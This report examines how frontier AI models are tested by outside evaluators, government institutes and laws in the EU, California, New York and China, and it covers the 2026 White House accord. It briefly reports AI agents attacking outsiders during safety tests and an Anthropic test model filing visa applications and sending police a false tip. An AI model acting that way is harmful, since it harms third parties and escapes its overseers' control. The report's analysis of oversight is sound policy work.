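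Readers can see these conclusions but not most of the evidence behind them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. The assessment looks closer to Level 2 than Level 1 because METR examined the company's research as a whole, although the assessment covered only one kind of risk.

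The public still learned something new from the access. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public risk report from August with the private version that METR had read. The public report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public statement was accurate as an estimate, but it didn't show how close the company thought it was to its own threshold. Readers learned this only because an outsider had seen both versions.

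### Who pays, who chooses and who can veto

METR doesn't accept money from AI companies or donations from employees of frontier AI companies. It is funded mainly by donations from foundations and individuals, and has a small contract with the EU AI Office. But it relies on AI companies for access and significant amounts of free tokens. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies grant access voluntarily, evaluators "have to stay on their good side".

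One case suggests that this pressure has limits. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little catastrophic risk from automated research, and found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support it. Anthropic had cooperated with the review, and it gave METR deeper access later that year. But a company that reacts badly to criticism can choose not to invite the evaluator back, and the public may never learn why.

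The developer also usually chooses the evaluator. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It requires evaluators to have relevant expertise, hold no shares in the company they evaluate and be financially independent of it. These conditions are sensible, but Anthropic itself decides which evaluators meet them.

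Contracts differ most in what the developer can do to the final text. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the publication. METR had an informal understanding that the staff would check only for confidential material, and METR did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on private information, so METR warned readers not to treat the test as robust formal oversight.

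In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) described a contract that gave Anthropic even more power by letting it veto the whole review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers kept their conclusions, but they saw only its internal risk report. In the eleven-week study, METR saw much more and had a right to reveal that material was missing, yet Anthropic redacted far more. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of independence, because a company has little to remove when the evaluator has seen few of its secrets.

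Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose financial ties, that standard contract terms stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and that people wait before moving between auditing and the industry. They also want a body to supervise auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the accountants of listed companies in the United States, and research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Some of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that assess AI, so they have an interest in a larger role for auditors, although their proposals would also restrict those organisations.

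### Testing without an invitation

Researchers without a contract can choose their own questions and publish without asking the developer. But they risk losing their accounts or facing legal action if the terms of use forbid attempts to defeat safeguards. A researcher who finds a serious jailbreak may decide it is safer to keep quiet.

Brundage and colleagues want developers and lawmakers to create "safe harbors", rules that would protect good-faith safety research and auditing from such consequences, as long as auditors follow established best practices. A developer can promise not to sue or ban a researcher, but it can't bind a prosecutor or another company whose systems the research affects, so some of the protection would have to come from law.

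The protection also has to leave someone responsible for damage. In July 2026, safety tests at AISI and OpenAI ended with AI agents attacking outsiders. Typing prompts into a chatbot poses little danger of that kind, but a researcher who gives an agent tools and internet access could harm people who never agreed to take part. It is therefore reasonable to require proper containment before granting protection.

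### Reasons for secrecy and the replies

Developers worry that each outsider with access gives attackers another way in. Two incidents at METR support this concern. In August, METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

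Evaluators can reduce the risk by limiting who has access to confidential information. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to a few auditors on the company's premises, or using AI to summarise material that no outsider may read. They point out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors and potential buyers. These methods protect the company's information, but the public has to rely on the auditors' judgement.

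Trade secrets are harder to deal with because the commercial and safety reasons for keeping them overlap. Anthropic's redactions protect its lead over rivals, and may also keep those rivals from moving faster, which matters if a faster race is more dangerous. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason contributed to the redactions.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, not just their verdicts. Companies learn about one another's safety methods mainly from public documents, because sharing details privately with competitors is legally and socially difficult. Scientists outside the industry, who would gain much less from rapid progress, could help decide which precautions are good enough. Publishing evidence would also expose weak or overly friendly evaluators. Cotra accepts that evaluators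 can't publish everything. In its report on the Hugging Face attack, METR explained its methods but left out its prompts and code.

This argument is strongest for safety practices, such as how a company monitors its agents, because rivals who copied them would become safer. It is weaker for evidence about how fast a company's research is progressing, because rivals may learn from it how to speed up their own.

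Cotra thinks it is too early to focus on verifying companies' claims about losing control of AI, because most of the claims are too vague to prove or disprove. Brundage and colleagues have more confidence in expert auditors who draw conclusions from confidential material. Anthropic's claim about research speed was unusually precise, and METR could compare it with internal figures. Even so, METR found that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about how to combine it. Adding auditors with the same access might not resolve that uncertainty, and outside scientists can't help without seeing the evidence.

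## Which governments get to test models before release

Most governments, like METR, can examine an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. Britain's AISI and its American counterpart rely on voluntary access. The European Union has had legal power to evaluate models since August 2026, but as far as is publicly known, it has used its new powers only to request information.

### How an institute gets an unreleased model

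Testing before release starts with an agreement between the government's institute and the developer. The US centre announced its first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. It later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

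NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the American agreements, which let CAISI evaluate models before and after public release. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. Experts from across government can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also allow tests in classified facilities, where testers can work with secret information about threats.

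The institute then has to finish its work in the time the developer allows. A US order of June 2026 provides for up to 30 days of government access to some models. Institutes give their findings to the developer privately so it can fix the flaws, as OpenAI did in 2025 after reports from the American and British institutes. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI's pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities.

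The public sees only some of the results. By May 2026 the American centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. It has since stopped publishing its reports, and in August Congress began asking why, according to ABC News. An institute has good reason to keep quiet about a flaw that nobody has fixed. But if it publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it tested a model or how well the model did.

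### Four institutes compared

The table compares the two best-known institutes with the EU's regulator and a smaller institute, Singapore's.

| Institute | Legal power over developers | How it gets models | What it has tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | None | Voluntary access | Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, some before release |
| US centre (CAISSI) | None | Voluntary agreements with five developers | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of unreleased models |
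| EU AI Office | Can request information, evaluate and restrict models, and fine developers | Can demand access | Two models in a joint cyber exercise |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | None | Mainly published models in its joint exercises | Llama 3.1 405B, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, among others |

Singapore doesn't need permission to test a model that anyone can download, but the developer has already released that model, so the results can influence only later ones.

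Most of the leading developers are American, yet the United States spends far less on its institute than Britain spends on AISI. ABC News puts the American budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's, which implies a British budget of roughly $80 million. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) cites Bloomberg's description of AISI as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world.

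The last two letters of CAISSI, formerly CAISI, stand for "Super Intelligence". In September, President Trump ordered federal agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence", but some still use the old one, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). The centre still belongs to the Commerce Department and evaluates advanced models for safety and capabilities.

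The US centre's leadership is unsettled. One director lost the job in April within days of getting it, and the next resigned after a few months. The head of NIST, the centre's parent institute, has been acting director since. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three of the centre's senior officials will answer to Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

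Critics told ABC News that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen. A better-funded centre would run better tests, but while its reports remain unpublished, outsiders couldn't tell whether political pressure had changed any of them.

### The order of June 2, 2026

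Trump's executive order of June 2 gave the deciding role to another body, the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the full text of the order, describes a test of AI models' hacking abilities and a voluntary programme for models that do well on it.

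The order gave officials from several departments 60 days to develop a classified benchmark and a way of setting a threshold. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask the government whether a model they are developing qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners. The order expressly creates no licensing or approval requirement.

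The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If a developer plans to give a model to its partners on October 1 and to everyone else on November 1, the government's access could begin on September 1. Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer could offer a week of access and still be taking part.

A draft in May had allowed 90 days. Trump refused to sign it, telling reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Some industry officials had wanted only 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. In Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, the White House adviser David Sacks welcomes the cut to 30 days because companies can now take part without delaying their releases. Thirty days is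 longer than METR's ten business days with Mythos 5.1 and enough for automated hacking tests, but too short for uplift trials, which can take months.

The benchmark also covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be a covered model. To test it, the government would have to rely on CAISI's separate agreements, which Davis Wright Tremaine, an American law firm, says focus on biological and chemical risks as well as cybersecurity. The order does not mention CAISI by name, but it requires officials to consult the Commerce Department through NIST. BGR says the May draft had left out the commerce secretary.

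The text's only criteria for choosing trusted partners are the aims of promoting secure innovation and protecting critical infrastructure. In July, two people told CNBC that the administration was dictating which companies and other organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Until then, the developers had decided for themselves. The White House maintained that participation was voluntary (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). If CNBC's sources are right, participation is more voluntary in law than in practice. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine had warned in June that the government might use early access to impose informal requirements.

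The 60 days ended on August 1. The following Monday, the White House confirmed that the voluntary framework was complete but declined to describe its contents or name a starting date, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

### How much needs to be secret

Secrecy is easiest to justify for the test questions. A hard hacking benchmark may contain unpatched software flaws or reveal how the NSA breaks into computers. Published tasks could also end up in models' training data. The government has some reason to hide the threshold too, since a developer that knew the exact score could keep a model just below it. Companies will be reluctant to hand over unreleased models unless the government protects their trade secrets.

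The main objection is that errors may go unnoticed. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. Even public hacking benchmarks contain faults, such as the Intercode prompt that gave the wrong file name. A classified benchmark could easily contain similar mistakes, and far fewer people would be able to notice them.

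Developers can't contest the result either. Breaking Defense quotes Christopher Koopman, head of the think tank Abundance Institute: "You can decline the program. You can’t decline the label." Davis Wright Tremaine says the government could widen or narrow the range of covered models without telling the public.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a way to check the benchmark without publishing it. The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decisions. The centres' review would add time and cost, but it could catch technical mistakes. The centres would be less independent of the government than of the companies, because they work under contract to the Defense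 Department, which includes the NSA.

The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. This seems unlikely to do harm, since a list of qualifications would not help anyone hack a computer. It would let a hospital or a bank see whether it could apply, and make favouritism easier to spot. Much the same applies to publishing the framework's basic procedures. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that this did not mean the government would "broadcast" unclassified material, but did not name a specific danger that publication would create.

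### The dispute over Britain's access

On September 24, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. According to Stan, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross leads. A senior American official said that the government wanted to make sure its own systems were secure first, and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model, "because they’re American companies".

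A government has an obvious interest in repairing its own computers before more people can use a powerful hacking tool. But testing first need not exclude an ally, since both countries could finish before release. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI, so the institute could not test it before release. Anthropic's announcement limited the model to "a set of U.S. organizations", though the company said it was working with the US government to include more domestic and international partners.

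Press accounts differ in how firmly they connect Anthropic's decision to the request. Stan writes only that the company appeared to have agreed to the request, while Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, describes an order that prompted Anthropic to restrict access. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that Anthropic had twice within a month declined to submit a model to AISI.

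The Telegraph reported on October 11 that the administration had reversed its decision. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), developers could again give Britain early access without defying the White House, although the administration, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. Butcher adds that the change also covered Google DeepMind's models and followed lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister.

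Cavanaugh and Camilleri still regarded access as restored when they wrote on November 17. They put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. AISI actually lost access for longer. Anthropic published its test results for Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 40 days before the reported reversal.

The reversal allowed companies to share their models but did not require them to. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI can no longer count on privileged access, and that only legislation could let it compel companies. Even with such a law, a developer could face a British demand for a model and an American request to withhold it. Britain's bargaining power would then depend largely on how much the company wanted to do business there.

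### Who received Mythos and who waited

Governments also want access to powerful models for their own defence. Anthropic's Claude Mythos could find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software. Breaking Defense reports that the company delayed the model's release and gave a preview to 150 major organisations in cyber defence, so they could fix flaws before criminals and hostile states found them. Anthropic calls this programme Project Glasswing, and OpenAI runs a similar one called Daybreak.

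Joining such a programme is different from testing a model for safety, and a country can have one kind of access without the other. A bank in Project Glasswing uses Mythos to look for weaknesses in its own software, while an institute such as AISI tries to find out what malicious users could do with the model.

Anthropic does not fully control who gets access to its models. Sources told CNBC in July that the partner lists for Glasswing and Daybreak now needed government approval. According to Stan, Bloomberg reported that the US government had blocked Anthropic earlier in the year from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. A foreign government may therefore have to persuade both Anthropic and Washington to give it access.

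Britain had Mythos 5 by late July, when AISI ran it on simulated networks. The EU negotiated for access and got it later. On September 10, AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency had received Mythos 5 and was testing it. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) put the delay at three months. By then Mythos 5.1 was already out, but only for American organisations, so the EU was testing the previous version.

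The European agency could still find flaws in software that Europeans use and warn the people responsible for it, but its tests came too late to affect the release of Mythos 5. Other governments without an agreement had to wait for Anthropic to widen access, with no published date or criteria.

### What the EU's legal power adds

Of the four bodies' governments, only the EU can punish a developer for refusing to cooperate with its tests. Since August 2, the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, has been able to evaluate models before release, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on September 11 that the Commission could also withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

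The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, disclosed requests about security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, says the office sent these requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after the summer's hacking incidents because it had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

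These document requests already go beyond AISI's powers, because AISI can't legally demand more when a voluntary disclosure falls short. But documents can't show what a model would do under a new test. Neither the requests nor the EU's access to Mythos 5 is a compelled evaluation. The access came after negotiation, and it went to the EU's cybersecurity agency instead of the AI Office.

The limits of the power are also in dispute. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about how far the AI Act, the law behind the power, applies to the hacking cases. The answer matters for access before release, because the incidents happened during companies' own tests, and an unreleased model is also not yet on sale.

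Developers may also keep their strongest models out of Europe. According to Cornelißen, the Commission would not say which versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were available in the EU. Anthropic could argue that Mythos 5.1, which it offered only to American organisations, is outside the EU's jurisdiction. The Commission could reply that Fable 5.1, the version for general use, has the same weights. If Fable is on sale in Europe, testing those weights would show much of what Mythos can do.

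## Laws and pledges that call for testing

A government without access to an unreleased model can still require its developer to run tests and explain the results. The European Union, California and China have such laws in force, and New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027. The US federal government has no such law and relies on a pledge that six companies signed in September 2026.

### What the laws require

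The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must evaluate these models, test them against attacks, reduce the risks they find, protect the weights and report serious incidents.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns these brief duties into a procedure. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act applies to companies whether or not they sign. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed all of it, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show by other means that it complies with the Act.

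Under the safety chapter, a company must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other risks. The company decides how much risk is acceptable but must justify its decision to the EU AI Office. Its testers must try as hard to elicit the model's capabilities as a realistic attacker could. The chapter also calls for independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched and found nobody qualified.

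California's law, SB 53, leaves more to the company. It follows the "trust but verify" principle from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company sets thresholds, tests for catastrophic risk and uses outside evaluators, but the law does not prescribe any test or define what result is too dangerous. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

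New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, which would have banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban and made the act similar to SB 53. New York's law still gives companies less time to report incidents than SB 53 does, and it sets a higher fine for repeat violations.

China regulates generative AI mainly as a service offered to the public. Since August 2023, a company whose service could sway public opinion or mobilise people has had to pass a security assessment and register before launch. The assessment mostly concerns the content of the service's answers. For example, a supporting standard requires at least 90% of answers to be acceptable in a sample of 1,000 or more questions. The rules don't cover models that a company uses only internally, and they don't specifically require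 tests of whether a model could help make a weapon or escape control.

| | European Union | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations on the EU market | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties only for those with annual revenue over $500 million | Developers above the same computing and revenue limits | Providers of generative AI services to the public in mainland China |
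| What they must test | Four named risks and any others they identify | Catastrophic risks, by their own methods | Much the same as in California | Mainly the content a service produces |
| Who may check | AI Office, which can run its own evaluations | Emergency services office receives reports and the attorney general enforces the law; neither has a special right to test models | New office in the state's financial regulator; attorney general | Cyberspace Administration and other regulators |
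| What becomes public | Summaries of the framework and model report, where needed to deal with systemic risk | Framework and a report on each new model, with redactions | Framework and a report on each new model, with redactions | Names of registered services |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Suspension of the service, and penalties under other laws |
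| Date of effect | August 2025 for duties, August 2026 for fines | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 15, 2023 |

China may extend its rules. On November 3, 2026, its economic planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). Such standards could apply to a model during training, long before the current assessment. It is unclear from the announcement whether developers would have to test for dangerous capabilities.

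### One release in the EU and California

Suppose an American company with $20 billion in annual revenue trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The company has signed the Code and plans to release the model in both places on June 1.

A company has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will pass the EU's computing limit, which will probably be before training ends. California doesn't require an equivalent notice. Both the EU and California require a safety framework, and a company can write one document for both, as Anthropic has done. The company sends the full version to the EU's AI Office and publishes a version that meets California's rules on redaction.

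Tests that satisfy the EU, such as a virology trial or hacking test, can also be used for California, because California accepts the methods described in the company's own framework. Most of the duplicated work is in the reporting. By June 1, the company normally has to give the AI Office a detailed model report and publish a separate report for California. Both describe the risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. California asks only for summaries, but the AI Office also expects a full argument for why the remaining risk is acceptable.

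The EU and Californian duties differ more in the risks they cover. Only the EU requires an assessment of harmful manipulation. Both cover cyberattacks, but California's definition includes only those that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. A model that makes a human hacker far more effective could therefore be a serious risk under the EU rules but fall outside California's definition.

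California requires more reporting than the EU on models that companies use only internally. Large developers must send the state's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The EU's requirements apply only to models on the European market. A company that offered a model only to American organisations would still have to publish a report under California law, but could argue that it had no duties under EU law.

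Suppose that in July an agent running on the released model breaks into another company's server and copies its data, but nobody is hurt. The Code gives the developer five days to make an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach. California allows 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but most of the incidents it defines this way involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls and this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If the agent did not do this, the developer may not have to report the break-in to California.

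The attack on Hugging Face raises the same question, since nobody was physically hurt. Other laws may still apply. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a class action against OpenAI alleging that the attack broke a law on computer access and fraud.

Few of these duties conflict, because the company can usually satisfy both by meeting the stricter one. A conflict is most likely over access. The AI Office could demand to test a model that the White House had asked the company to keep from foreign institutions, and only the AI Office's demand would be legally binding.

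The penalties also give the company a much stronger financial reason to comply in the EU than in California. The largest EU fine would be $600 million, or 3% of its revenue, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California. A fine that small is unlikely on its own to change a decision about a model worth billions, but it may still matter if the finding damages the company's reputation or helps someone suing it.

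### The Joint Commitment of September 29

On September 29, 2026, a year after California's governor signed SB 53, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its four-point plan is called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball. In *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) list the executives as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI, now part of SpaceX. In *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, Stan (2026) writes that Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but didn't sign, and that Zuckerberg reportedly drafted the text.

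Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. It also ensures that models don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
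3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on the findings.

The pledge goes further than SB 53 on outside checks. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it uses outside evaluators but doesn't require it to hire any. However, none of the four points sets a threshold, specifies what the auditor may see or requires the company to publish the findings. An auditor who only checks whether controls work as designed could also approve a weak control. For example, a company that says it will review 1% of its agents' work, and does so, would pass, but its reviews would miss most misbehaviour.

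The White House announced no way to enforce the pledge. Trump called it "morally binding", and House Speaker Mike Johnson called it a statement of voluntary principles. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports Trump's argument that the companies will police each other because their businesses are at stake if something goes wrong. The companies do share an interest in avoiding a disaster that would turn the public against them. But they can't inspect one another's models, and a company that skips a precaution may get ahead of its rivals long before anyone notices.

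Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, thinks only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. The signatories acknowledged in the text that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", and Amodei called the accord "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

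On October 4, Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force. It adopted its charter on October 15, which Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, says began a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. That period ends on February 12, 2027. The task force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models. The task force's chair, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross lead a working group on the accord, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

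The clearest sign of implementation came in December, when the six companies, after meeting the task force, agreed to hire external auditors by December 31 and set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Deadlines make it easier to notice when a company does nothing. But the auditors are due before the standards, so companies may choose auditors before anyone has settled what they should check. A company could also meet the December deadline just by signing a contract.

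The industry might eventually write and enforce the standards itself. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Clayton may let companies set up a self-regulatory organisation. American stockbrokers have such a body, but it works under a federal regulator and can bar people from the business. An AI body without legal backing would have little power over a company that left.

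### The demand for incident reports

The task force used much firmer language about incidents. On October 9, after a disclosure by Anthropic, it said that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm, and that the process "is not optional" (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*).

One of Anthropic's test models submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the State Department's website, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, and an official said its systems had not been hacked. Police in Philadelphia separately said an Anthropic model had sent them a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September and contacted the State Department on October 8.

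Neither California nor EU law would clearly have required a report of the visa applications, because they caused no injury and involved no break-in. The task force's demand therefore covers incidents that the laws miss, but it is also the hardest of these duties to enforce. The statement does not define "incident" or "immediately", set a penalty for failing to report, or cite a law that would allow one.

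Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and vice chair of the task force, is to build a system through which companies can warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at the October 15 meeting, according to a White House summary relayed by Bloomberg and cited by Stan. A reporting system could be useful without penalties, since companies might share near misses more freely if they don't expect a fine. But the task force has told them that late notice "will not be tolerated", which could discourage a company from reporting something it found weeks ago.

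### Bills in Congress

Congress has not passed a law on testing frontier models. Duball describes Congress as at an impasse and reports that Trump still opposes federal legislation. Johnson said technological progress had made the proposals in an earlier House report obsolete. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president also prefers working with AI companies to regulating them.

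Supporters of a federal law disagree over its terms. On October 16, Politico published a leaked bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Anthropic's bill would not require evaluators to be licensed, and the government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

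If evaluators needed a licence, the government could exclude one that approved every model it tested, which would partly solve the problem of developers choosing their own evaluators. But there are few qualified evaluators, and a slow or expensive licensing process could shut out new ones. Officials could also withhold a licence from a critic. The case for licensing is stronger when the government must go to court to stop a release, because the evaluator's report might be the main evidence and a judge would need some assurance that the evaluator was competent and independent.

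The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. A single federal law would spare companies from preparing similar documents for California, New York and other states, but if it were weaker than the state laws it replaced, companies would also have fewer duties. Congress has been reluctant to override state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on them from a budget bill. SB 53 offers a narrower solution, since California can let companies follow federal rules on incident reporting if those rules are at least as strict as its own.

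### Enforcing a company's own framework

A law that makes companies follow their own frameworks could make their tests more alike, or it could give legal backing to the differences. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, examines how California should carry out SB 53. It defends the flexible approach of letting companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, which should help governments write better rules later. The study argues that because AI changes quickly, rules written too early may lock in ineffective policies, but waiting leaves people exposed to serious risks.

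Several contributors have since moved to organisations with an interest in the result. One works at Anthropic, an adviser to the project works at OpenAI, and another contributor works at the Californian office that receives the reports. Their arguments should still be judged on their merits, but readers should know about these ties.

SB 53 should narrow some differences between companies. Of the twelve company frameworks that METR compared in 2025, three had no capability thresholds. Every large developer covered by the law must now explain how it defines and assesses such thresholds. Developers must also publish their frameworks and report on new models, so outsiders can compare companies more easily. According to Singer and colleagues, the law has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois.

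SB 53 does much less to make the thresholds themselves consistent. Because OpenAI and Meta measure added risk against different baselines, they could still draw opposite conclusions from the same biology result. Both would comply with the law if they published their rules and followed them, and California would then be enforcing different rules for each company.

The law may encourage vague promises, because California can't fine a company for missing a deadline the company never set. Singer and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California must make early, along with which companies to cover and how to sort incident reports. If the state accepts general descriptions, careful companies will have a reason to make theirs less precise. If it requires companies to name their tests, their elicitation methods and the results that trigger action, they will gain less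 from being vague, although they could still choose different thresholds.

Under SB 53, a company can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is separate from the compliance framework that California enforces, so the company can change a promise in the policy without necessarily changing the framework.

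## Why smaller states, evaluators and developers have less access

California can require a large developer to report on its tests, but this doesn't give anyone else the means to repeat those tests. An outsider needs money for computing, specialists, a secure place to run the tests and suitable questions, often in languages other than English. To test an unreleased model, the outsider also needs the developer's consent. For governments, money is probably not the biggest of these barriers, though it is the easiest to measure.

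### What a test costs

The computing cost of a test is roughly

cost = tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt × price per token

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 10 attempts at each of 200 tasks, and each attempt uses 2 million tokens. At $5 per million tokens, the total of 4 billion tokens costs $20,000. The evaluator also has to pay staff and, in an uplift trial, the participants.

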